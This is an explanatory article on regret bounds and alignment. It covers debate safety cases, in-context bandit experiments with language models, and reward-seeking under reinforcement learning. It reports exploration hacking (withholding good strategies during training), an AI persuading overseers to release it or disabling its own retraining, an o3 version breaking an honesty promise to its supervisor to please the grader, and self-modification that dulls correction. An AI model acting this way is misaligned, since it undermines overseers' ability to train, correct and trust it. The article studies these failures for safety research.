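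2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues suggest a regret bound of order ρk√T + ρε′T. The second term covers errors that remain even at equilibrium, and grows in proportion to T. If ε′ is 1%, this term adds $1 per decision for the coding agent, however long the agent runs. The bound is therefore not sublinear, and the argument needs claim 4 to show that the remaining errors are tolerable.

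Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Whether training explored well

Claim 1 has the largest acknowledged gap. A debater might avoid a winning strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it (*exploration hacking*). For example, it might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Its rewards would then level off as if it had found the best strategy.

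The safety case therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that its reward didn't depend on exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain a robust guarantee, and expect it to require new methods for examining a network's internals. Their evidence that training can reach the equilibrium is also weak, because it comes from fast algorithms for similar games that are small enough to write out as a table.

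In a comment on the forum version of UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, one reader argued that completely solving exploration hacking would be almost as hard as solving alignment. If an AI knew a password that people could check but never guess, training would have to make the AI reveal it. Trial and error wouldn't find the password, so the rewards seen in training wouldn't show that anything was missing.

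### What the debate theorem proves

Claim 2 has a proof under strong assumptions. The proof addresses *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose a debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but neither can work out which interval contains a factor. In older forms of debate, the honest opponent has to identify the false subclaim, so it loses.

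*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that a prover divides its claim into subclaims and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the subclaims are about which of q intervals contains the factor, the estimator can give each interval a probability of 1/q. The prover can't tell which probability is badly wrong, so it gets little reward.

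An honest prover can win only if its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability s if, whenever each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most p, the conclusion changes with probability at most s·p. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has s = 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps has s = 100. The protocol tends to reject unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

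For a debate with d levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly if the debaters are within ε/s^(d+1) of equilibrium. (This ε is a parameter of the theorem, not the limit in claim 3.) With s = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.01, the guaranteed accuracy is above 95%, but the debaters must be within about 2.4 millionths of their best possible payoffs, where the payoff from the final round can be as large as 1. For all but about one question in 410,000, the prover must also have a stable argument and know the answer to every subclaim in it.

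The proof constructs the estimator by online gradient descent, correcting its probabilities whenever some test can distinguish them from the truth. A regret bound limits the number of corrections. With five subclaims per level and a tolerance of 2.4 millionths, the limit is about 5 × 10^13. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a good estimator of limited size exists. The original definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

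Even if debate works as the theorem describes, its answers are only as good as the human judgements at the end of the debate. Random mistakes should average out, but training could reinforce systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. For instance, a debater might use a word in different senses in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim wouldn't notice. In its research agenda, UK AISI suggests a protocol that reports uncertainty whenever errors in a small, unknown fraction of human judgements could reverse the answer.

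The experimental evidence is mixed. Buhl and colleagues report that debate had improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but had not done so in other settings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI. Success rates in all four games fell as the AI became stronger.

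Irving, who co-authored both the theorem and the safety case, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that obfuscated arguments still had no good solution. He said nobody could yet prove that such oversight would work, even in a toy model of superintelligent AI. He also said that current models' debates fall apart after a few turns, so experiments with them provide little evidence about much stronger systems.

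### An average error rate and a limit at every moment

For claim 3, the developers subject every answer and action to debate and retrain the system every k steps. Buhl and colleagues consider the argument straightforward, but say it needs evidence that updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model.

A regret bound doesn't fully support this claim, because it limits total losses, not the error rate at each moment. In the earlier hospital example, after the patients changed, Hedge favoured a formula with a 60% error rate for about 3,300 patients without violating its bound. To keep the error rate below ε throughout, developers would also need to limit how quickly conditions can change, or stop using the system when they do.

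### Can developers engineer low stakes?

For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues assume the system uses every uncaught error to do as much harm as it can. They argue that successful sabotage would require at least Z bad actions, more than the agent could take in one run.

Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and Z is 50. The average run has ten bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 50 or more in a run is below one in 10^18. But a system that took 50 bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same average rate, and could sabotage a fifth of its runs. The argument therefore needs a limit on bad actions within each run.

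A separate check on the final paper provides some protection. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate has a 5% chance of missing a flaw, five independent debates would all miss it about three times in ten million. But if a misleading argument that fools the judge once would fool it every time, the chance of missing the flaw is still 5%.

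A more basic objection is that a capable system might need only one decision to escape these limits. A reader of the forum version expected the debaters, the simulated judge or both together to persuade someone to let them out. If these systems also stopped the retraining, k would in effect become infinite and Christiano's bound would no longer apply.

A co-author replied that claim 4 was the weakest part of the sketch, and agreed that people might not maintain the restrictions and that the agent might interfere with its own training inside the datacentre. But the co-author thought other security measures could deal with these threats for a period, while debate caught subtler sabotage.

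This reply is plausible for a system that people can isolate and whose work they can check before acting on it. The offline datacentre reduces ρ physically, so it doesn't rely on the agent's good intentions. But the regret bound takes ρ as given, so evidence that the isolation works has to come from security testing. The protection could also weaken over time. Buhl and colleagues note that online training may make the agent more capable, so it might later need fewer bad actions to cause harm. They assume that the system is not extremely superhuman.

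The paper that leaves the datacentre may itself be high-stakes. If a company uses it to decide how to train a much more powerful system, one false conclusion could matter more than everything else the agent does. Honest answers can be harmful too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters may still disclose undesirable information in the transcript.

### Questions the institute wants answered

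Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails where even a few errors could cause great harm. As a partial solution, they suggest extending the argument by applying methods like online training to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. The system could then generate many candidates and reduce its regret further.

AISI includes this idea in its list of learning-theory questions. It also asks how to maintain an error rate of ε during deployment, since online training guarantees only good average behaviour. It then asks how to restrict what a system can do in the cases where it still errs. Another question is how quickly models forget safety constraints during repeated fine-tuning. This affects the whole approach because retraining that corrects one kind of error might weaken earlier safeguards.

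The institute asks whether a system can abstain from unsafe or uncertain questions while its overseer still learns as much as possible and regret stays bounded. Liaw and Plaut's abstaining learner achieves sublinear regret, but only for stateless problems whose rewards change smoothly. *The Oversight Game* (2025) proves that an agent can minimise human oversight and remain safe under certain conditions on how the agent and the human interact. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a method with formal guarantees on error rates in use for agents that take a series of actions.

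The institute also wants an algorithm with sublinear regret even if the environment contains traps and is outside the hypothesis class. It suggests password-guessing games as a test. The mentor-based and infra-Bayesian bounds each cover only part of this problem.

UK AISI's funding programme has awarded £27 million to 60 projects across AI alignment. One of them, described in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, tests a training method designed to follow a known probability distribution, which could make the results of training easier to predict.

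That is relevant to claim 1. Resolution, a research organisation that Irving and others founded in 2026, warns that debate is useless if training cannot reach the safe equilibria in practice. Its founders plan to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves, and to use experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

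## Learning inside a model whose weights are frozen

In late 2026, the weights of most deployed language models change only when the developer releases a new version. Cursor Tab has frequent releases, but its weights are fixed between them. A model's behaviour can still change between releases because its input changes. A chatbot's input for each reply includes the conversation so far, and a coding agent's input includes the results of its earlier commands. Some products also store notes and add them to the input of later sessions.

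Researchers call learning with frozen weights *in-context learning*. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, define it as using a trained model to solve a new problem by putting the problem's description and data in the prompt, without updating the weights. The ability emerges when developers train large models on a great deal of text, usually without training them explicitly for it.

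### A frozen network as a learner

An agent built on a frozen model can be a learner in the formal sense. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, describe such an agent in three parts. A program ρ writes the history as text, the network π turns that text into more text, and a parser φ extracts an action. For a history h, the whole agent is

λ(h) = φ(π(ρ(h))).

This is a policy over histories, so researchers can measure its regret just as they would for Hedge.

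The way ρ represents the history is therefore part of the learner. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had language models repeatedly choose routes through a simulated road network. When the prompt summarised past rounds instead of giving a full transcript, the models' choices were more stable and closer to the pattern in which no driver gains by switching routes. Listing each driver's regret instead of its payoff had a similar effect.

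### How training can produce a learning algorithm

Suppose a network trains on many tasks, and each training text contains some evidence about a task followed by the best action for it. Training with the logarithmic loss rewards accurate probabilities, so the ideal network gives each action the probability

P(this action is best | the evidence so far).

The network chooses each action with the same probability as posterior sampling does, so it can behave like a Bayesian learner even though nobody programmed it to use Bayes' rule.

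Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, prove a no-regret theorem along these lines. Each training task has a hidden list z of the losses of the available actions, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The text reports noisy observations of z, called ℓ_1 to ℓ_t, and then names the action with the lowest loss in z. If the noise is Gaussian too, the network can represent the right probabilities and training finds them, then the network chooses the action with the lowest value of

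(ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_t) + η_t · (random noise).

This is the no-regret algorithm *follow the perturbed leader*. In the simplest case, η_t grows roughly as √t. The noise prevents an adversary from predicting the choice, but the algorithm still comes to favor a consistently better action, because that action's lead grows in proportion to t, faster than η_t. The theorem covers any sequence of bounded losses, even though the hidden losses stay fixed within each training task.

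The proof assumes that the network follows this rule on every history, but training can check this only on histories like those in the data. Experiments often avoid this problem by drawing training and test tasks from the same source, as *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) does. A guarantee for that case bounds Bayesian regret, with the training tasks as the prior, so it is weak for tasks that are rare in training and doesn't cover tasks that are absent from it. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for models such as GPT-4, whose training texts may give the wrong action or no action at all.

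### The first measurements

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The models received only the results of their own choices. For comparison, the researchers ran UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that uses the same optimism principle as UCRL2.

With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 often settled on one button too early. In more than 60% of the 20 runs, each 500 rounds long, it never chose the best button again after the early rounds. Each of these runs then lost 0.2 in expected reward per round. If the pattern continued, average regret would stay above 0.12 per round, so total regret would grow linearly with the number of rounds.

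A short test can miss this failure. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the same prompt had a higher median reward than UCB, even though in five of its ten runs it never chose the best button in the last 50 rounds.

Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the prompt combined a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and with what average reward. In 3% of its 40 runs, each 200 rounds long, it never pressed the best button in the second half. This rose to 12% when the prompt listed every past round instead of the summary.

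Park and colleagues gave models easier feedback, showing them the loss of every action after each round, but let the losses change over time. GPT-4's regret appeared to grow sublinearly on most sequences and was sometimes lower than that of standard algorithms. GPT-4 also did well in repeated games against other language models.

One way to test whether regret grows sublinearly is to fit a curve of the form t^β to the regret after t rounds. A value of β below 1 suggests sublinear growth, though no finite experiment can prove it. Over 500 rounds of random losses, β was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for a standard algorithm. If these rates continued, doubling the number of rounds would multiply regret by about 1.8 for GPT-4o and 1.5 for the standard algorithm.

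They then designed sequences to make the models fail. In one, the model gives its probabilities for two actions, and then the more probable action gets a loss of 10 and the other gets 0. Over 100 rounds, a learner that never randomises has a regret of at least 500, while Hedge's would be at most 59. On this sequence and on a noisy alternating one, the tests could not rule out linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

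Summaries helped in the button experiment, but here they hurt GPT-4's performance on one highly patterned sequence. GPT-4 beat the standard algorithms when it could read every past round, but did much worse than them when it saw only each action's total loss. Totals hide patterns because they leave out the order of events, but this can't fully explain why GPT-4 did worse than the standard algorithms, which also use only totals.

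### Tests on newer models

Later tests found similar failures. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 models choose among ten buttons for 50 rounds. The larger models tried only 65% of the buttons on average, even when they reasoned step by step, and they tried almost no new ones after the first ten rounds. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in about 60% of those cases they still chose the button that had given the highest rewards so far.

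Longer reasoning helps models interpret evidence more than it helps them gather it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a game with four buttons in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons between 2 and 15 times, then names the 90% button. Perfect play succeeds 67.8% of the time. People averaged about 61%, similar to the best models.

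Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0 points. With extended reasoning, several models interpreted evidence as well as people or better, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, asked GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small Qwen model to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. Each model completed 30 runs of 50 rounds. All three usually committed to one agent within a few rounds, and in many runs they chose the less accurate one.

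The wording of a problem can affect a model's choices more than the rewards do. Austin and colleagues gave models three actions with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once was enough to find the best. They labelled the actions with random strings, with accurate ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest"), or with the top and bottom ranks swapped. The table shows regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best action, to 1, for always choosing the worst.

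| | Random strings | Accurate ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

UCB uses only the rewards, so the labels can't affect it. Gemini's performance held up fairly well when the ranks were swapped, but its regret rose to 0.56 when it had to recommend clothes and the most suitable-sounding ones gave the lowest rewards. The models also explored much more when the rewards were negative, although adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which action is best.

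Most of these experiments used small or older models on artificial problems. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied frontier agents on the realistic task of training other language models. The study did not measure regret, but in 1,338 attempts the agents changed strategy between consecutive training runs only 2.1% of the time. Giving an agent a single instruction partway through improved results by up to 17.44 points compared with letting it continue alone on the same budget.

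### Training on regret

Developers can also train a network to have low regret. Park and colleagues introduced a method in 2024 that trains a network to reduce its regret over many sequences of losses, without needing to be given the best actions. Small networks trained this way had low regret on both of the sequences where GPT-4 had failed to achieve it.

The bound in the accompanying theorem includes a term of order √(number of weights / number of training sequences). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with a billion weights would need 100 billion training sequences to reduce this term to 0.1.

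In July 2026, Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, analysed what such training can produce in a network with a single *attention* layer, the component that lets a language model combine information from different parts of its input. They found weights at which the network gives each action a probability proportional to

e^(−k × the action's total past loss),

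where k is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. This is Hedge with learning rate k. These weights are a *stationary point*, meaning that the gradient of the training loss is zero there, so gradient descent would stay there if it arrived. The theorem doesn't show that it will arrive. In experiments with three actions and 20 rounds, though, networks that started from random weights ended up close to Hedge. On average, only 2.7% of the probability was on different actions.

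They also trained for low swap regret, which compares a learner's results with those it would have had by systematically replacing some of its actions with others. The network has one *attention head* per action, and each head runs a separate copy of Hedge. The heads' outputs form a table of probabilities for switching from one action to another, and the network plays the mixture of actions that this switching leaves unchanged. Blum and Mansour's algorithm works the same way. The theorem again identifies a stationary point.

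In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, the trained model could have gained at most 0.063 more per round by replacing one action with another. The figure was 0.062 for Blum and Mansour's algorithm and 0.111 for random play. The model's result required tripling its trained learning rate. Without that change, the figure was 0.097.

Freezing such a network also freezes its learning rate, which suits only one horizon. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and a network has learned Hedge for N = 3 actions and 20 rounds, with a learning rate of η = 0.66. If it runs for T = 2,000 rounds, its regret bound, (ln N)/η + ηT/8, is about 167, compared with 33 for Hedge tuned for 2,000 rounds. The frozen network's bound never falls below about 0.08 per round. If two of the actions take turns being wrong, its regret grows at about that rate, so it isn't a no-regret learner.

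Park, Chen and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (2025). The model attempts each task several times, the attempts with the lowest regret become new training data, and the process repeats. A possible weakness is that a lucky first guess can produce low regret without good exploration. Still, a small network trained this way on bandits with 25 rounds tried many actions early and fewer later. Over 100 rounds, its fitted β was 0.65, down from 1.19 before training. The method also improved decisions by several language models, including GPT-4o mini.

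Ordinary reinforcement learning also helps. Schmied and colleagues found that it made Gemma 2 models explore more and lowered their regret, though they still explored suboptimally. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning did as well on familiar kinds of task as models trained to imitate good examples, and better on unfamiliar kinds, but still had subtle failures of exploration.

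### The bound on training and the learner it produces

These systems learn in two ways. Training sets the weights from data, and the frozen network then adjusts its behaviour to the history in its context. A bound on the training process limits the loss that the developers used in training. It covers in-context learning only if that loss was measured over whole histories of the same length and kind as those that occur in use.

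Suppose a hospital uses a frozen language model to choose warfarin doses and lets it keep notes on past patients. The hospital tests it on 10,000 separate patients, with the notes empty each time, and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the model fails on fewer than 0.03% of such patients. But this result applies only to the first patient after the notes are cleared. To get the same assurance for the thousandth patient, the hospital would need 10,000 independent runs of 1,000 patients each, or 10 million decisions.

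The text around a decision can also affect what the system learns. The swapped ranks raised regret without any change to the weights or rewards, so someone who names the tools or files an agent chooses between might mislead it in the same way. A bound on average loss over training tasks gives no protection if misleading names were rare or absent in training.

A low training loss does not determine what a network optimizes for as it adapts. Suppose a network chooses doses for a doctor's patients, and the right dose always pleased the doctor in training. One network could use its notes to learn which doses work, and another could use them to learn which doses please the doctor, with the same loss. The two would behave differently with a doctor who prefers the wrong dose.

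Retraining throughout deployment may be too slow to correct such problems. Christiano's bound depends on how many decisions the system makes before new data can influence it, but a model that reads its own history can change its behaviour from one decision to the next. But frozen weights make these changes easier to undo and investigate. Engineers can clear the notes to restore the original behaviour, or replay a stored history without one entry to see whether that entry caused a failure.

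Developers can also leave exploration to an ordinary algorithm outside the network. Choi and colleagues used an optimistic bandit algorithm to decide which other agent a language model should consult. They prove that its expected regret is of order √T log T if the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features the algorithm uses. Instructing the models to balance exploration and exploitation themselves, with the same information, often worked worse than choosing an agent at random.

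## Does gradient training behave like the learner in the theorems?

Christiano's argument for retraining during deployment depends on gradient descent being a no-regret method. It is one if the loss is *convex* in the weights, meaning the loss halfway between two settings of the weights is never above the average of their losses. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights.

The proof for convex losses is short. In round t the learner has weights w_t and pays the loss ℓ_t(w_t). It then subtracts η times the gradient, g_t. For any fixed weights u,

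|w_(t+1) − u|² = |w_t − u|² − 2η g_t·(w_t − u) + η²|g_t|².

If the loss is convex, then also

ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(u) ≤ g_t·(w_t − u).

So whenever the learner does worse than u, the middle term pulls its weights towards u. Adding up T rounds gives

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

where D is the distance from the starting weights to u and G is the length of the largest gradient. The best choice of η makes this DG√T.

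The toy network from the discussion of verifiers shows where the proof fails. Its two neurons have weights of 1 and −1, and it adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) to get |x|, the absolute value of x. Swapping the weights gives the same function, but halfway between the two settings both weights are 0 and the network always outputs 0. If the task is to output |x|, the loss is zero at both settings and positive halfway between them, so it isn't convex.

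Gradient descent can fail on this task forever. Suppose x is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, the loss is the squared error, and the weights start at 0.2 and 0.3. Neither neuron responds to negative inputs, so those inputs produce no gradient. Training raises the weights until they add to 1, which makes the output correct for positive x, but the network still outputs 0 for every negative x. Its regret against the weights 1 and −1 grows as T/6. With 100 neurons whose weights start with random signs, this failure is almost impossible, because some will respond to negative inputs.

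### The best model that training can find

For neural networks, Christiano changes the comparator from the best possible weights to the best model that training could find. He argues that if gradient descent misses good solutions, this hurts aligned and unaligned systems alike. That argument holds only if training can find an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one.

He also wrote that all the evidence he knew of was consistent with networks achieving an online regret bound in practice, and that he would revise his view if experiments showed otherwise.

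But this comparator depends on what training can do. When a reader asked which set of hypotheses regret would be measured against in Christiano's approach, Christiano replied that there is no explicit set. Saying that a model can learn to do X roughly means that it competes with a set of hypotheses that includes one that does X. By this definition, the toy network that started at 0.2 and 0.3 has almost no regret, because training could never have reached the right weights from there. Similarly, if training never produces an aligned model, one could conclude that no aligned model was in the comparison. The bound is useful for safety only if there is separate evidence that training can find an aligned model.

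The learner also needs to know its losses, and people can't evaluate every decision an AI system makes. Christiano proposes evaluating a random sample. If people check 1% of T decisions, a bound of order √(T/100) on the checked ones becomes a bound of order 100 × √(T/100), or 10√T, on all of them. This works only if the system can't tell which decisions people will check.

Christiano treats rare disasters as a separate and harder problem. If a network responds to unfamiliar inputs by disabling the process meant to correct it, retraining can't repair the error, even if networks learn well on average.

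### A prior that nobody has identified

Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learner has vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. This holds for Q-learning, an older method that estimates the value of each action in each state. It remains unproved for deep reinforcement learning, but Kosoy cites a possible starting point, a result by Allen-Zhu and others on what three-layer networks can learn from a fixed dataset.

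The claim depends heavily on the word "natural". For almost any learner, one could pick a prior that puts nearly all its weight on environments where the learner does well. The learner would then have low Bayesian regret but could still do badly in other environments. Until someone identifies the prior, nobody can tell whether it gives enough weight to the environments that matter for safety.

Byrnes objects that a proof would have to deal explicitly with whatever makes a system go wrong. This objection also applies to failures other than unwanted goals. Suppose advanced systems tend to develop new concepts that no longer match the terms in which people defined their objective, and only a particular design feature prevents this. A system without the feature would sometimes do badly on its objective, so a valid proof would have to use the feature.

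Kosoy replies that a proof in cryptography covers every attack without listing them. She also says that her framework does represent systems with unwanted goals, as harmful hypotheses in the prior. But a cryptographic proof can leave out individual attacks because its assumptions are precise and well justified. Nobody yet has such assumptions for deep learning, so Byrnes's objection still stands.

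### Simple policies before good ones

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, go some way towards describing what training prefers. They analyse an ideal learner that holds a probability distribution over a network's weights. After n episodes, the probability of weights w is proportional to

φ(w) · e^(−n · G_n(w)),

where φ is the prior and G_n(w) is an estimate of the policy's regret. Regret here means how far one policy falls short of the best policy in an average episode, not the total over training.

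Many settings of the weights produce nearly the same policy, and a simple policy usually has more of them. The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures this, with lower values for simpler policies. For large n, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

n · G + λ ln n.

Suppose policy 1 is simpler and policy 2 has lower regret. The learner prefers policy 1 until

n / ln n = (λ_2 − λ_1) / (G_1 − G_2).

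Elliott and colleagues looked for such switches in a game in which a mouse must find cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Training went through three stages. At first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose. Over 25 training runs, λ averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

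The last two stages differ by about 203. If the second stage's policy had a regret of 0.01 per episode, the ideal learner would abandon it after about 252,000 episodes. With a regret of 0.001, this would take about 3 million episodes.

This preference for simplicity doesn't contradict Christiano or Kosoy. By the time the learner switches, the delay has added 0.01 × 252,000, or about 2,500, to its regret. By the formula, this added regret always equals (λ_2 − λ_1) ln n, which grows slowly enough that the average per episode goes to zero. But engineers who froze the model after 200,000 episodes would keep the simpler policy. If both policies have the same regret in training, the learner never switches. Elliott and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the mouse, trained with the cheese always in the corner, kept heading there when the cheese was elsewhere.

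The theory describes the ideal learner, and nobody has proved how closely gradient descent follows it. The main theorem also assumes that no episode's return can exceed the best policy's expected return from the same start, which excludes most environments where luck matters. In the experiment, which used one small game, the stages appeared in the predicted order. This doesn't show that the network stayed at each stage because the policy was simple, since gradient descent can also stall where gradients are small.

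### Low error in training, high regret in use

So far we have treated the reward as given, but chatbot developers often train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings of answers, then train the chatbot to get high predicted ratings. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that the reward model can have low error on its data while the resulting policy has high regret.

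A problem with a single step shows why. Suppose every possible answer has a probability of at least c in the data, and the reward model's average error is at most ε. Its error on any one answer is then at most ε/c, so the answer with the highest predicted reward has

regret ≤ 2ε/c.

A low enough error therefore guarantees low regret, but the threshold depends on the dataset, and no single threshold works for all datasets. Suppose ε is 0.001 and one answer in a thousand in the data is harmful, with a true reward of 0. The reward model can predict a reward of 1 for that answer and be right about all the others, the best of which has a reward of 0.9. A chatbot that maximises predicted reward will then always give the harmful answer, with a regret of 0.9.

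More data of the same kind may not bring the error low enough. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token answers, so c can be at most 10^(−470). The paper proves that similar problems persist when developers penalise the policy for departing from a reference policy, for example with a KL penalty.

Even with the right reward, an agent can do worse in deployment than in training. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split this gap into a part due to changes in the environment and a part due to learning from limited experience. If the transitions between states change, their bound on the first part grows with the square of the episode's length. Their bound on the second part is very loose. For episodes of 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, one of its terms exceeds 100, the largest possible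 shortfall, until the agent has trained on about 400,000 episodes (at 95% confidence). Another term doesn't shrink with more episodes. In tests on two small games, agents did worse when the environment changed, and training in varied environments helped, as the theory predicts.

### Regret on the grader's reward

In reinforcement learning, training adjusts a model to earn reward from a *grader*, an automated process that scores its outputs. If the grader always rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the developers' intentions and a model that works out what the grader will reward can behave identically in training. Both then have zero regret, so no difference in reward would lead training to replace one with the other.

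A learner with low regret will tend to follow the grader even when the grader is wrong. Suppose that in 1% of a million training episodes the grader rewards the wrong answer, and that the intended answer earns 1 less reward in each of them. A model that always does what the developers intend has a regret of 10,000. A bound of √T would allow only 1,000, so a learner that meets it must give the rewarded answer in at least 9,000 of those 10,000 episodes. It could do so through many separate habits, such as padding answers in one kind of task, or through a general strategy of predicting the grader's judgement.

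In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test for the general strategy. They trained two copies of a model on separate sets of invented documents, which attributed opposite preferences to the grader. In one set, for example, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, while the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour. They used training rather than the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised a test.

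They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that did not include safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents that implied the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading documents that implied it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before reading any documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as it did after reading the ones that implied the grader rewarded finishing.

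The same trend appeared in 14 tests of coding style, where nothing moral was at stake. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over the run. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

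These results are evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not that it always does. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and did not find the effect. The training of o3 and Olmo 3 may differ in ways that matter, or the method may work less well on some models. The o3 versions also lacked safety training, so the percentages don't describe a released product.

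Reward-seeking could be hard to train away. Developers normally correct a bad habit by adding training cases where it earns low reward, but a model that predicts the grader correctly will get high reward on those cases too. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising a bad action might teach such a model only that graders dislike the action in that setting. Retraining during deployment has the same limitation, because it too rewards whatever the grader approves. The model's low regret in training provides no evidence about what it will do where it expects no grader.

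### How a trait spreads during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Its contributors also include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They hope these measurements will help people compare and test arguments that are now mostly qualitative.

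One such pressure may be variety in the training tasks. Suppose a model trains for a million episodes, split equally among 1,000 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind of task gets reinforcement from at most 1,000 episodes, but predicting the grader can help in all million. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate by the end, even if it is very rare at the start. In this model, the variety needed follows roughly a power law in the initial probability of reward-seeking, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

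This complicates the usual remedy for distribution shift, which is to train on more varied situations. Variety helped in Qian and colleagues' experiments, and in the cheese game it showed that heading for the corner was a mistake. But variety can distinguish two policies only if they earn different rewards somewhere in training. If an aligned policy and a reward-seeking one always earn the same reward, variety may help the reward-seeking one spread without exposing it.

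### Systems that change how they learn

Regret bounds also assume that the learner keeps to a specified update rule and hypothesis class. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, point out that a system able to modify itself might change both. It could become less sensitive to corrections, or lose the ability to represent the hypotheses that matter for safety. This could happen even if the system isn't hostile to people, because such changes might improve its performance on its current task.

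Suppose the program running Hedge in the hospital example, where the patients changed after the first 10,000, had set its own learning rate to zero just before the change because formula A was working well. It would have given about 9,000 wrong doses, as many as the frozen rule, instead of at most about 7,170. If it had deleted formula B instead, it might still have had low regret, because the comparison class would have shrunk to the remaining formulas.

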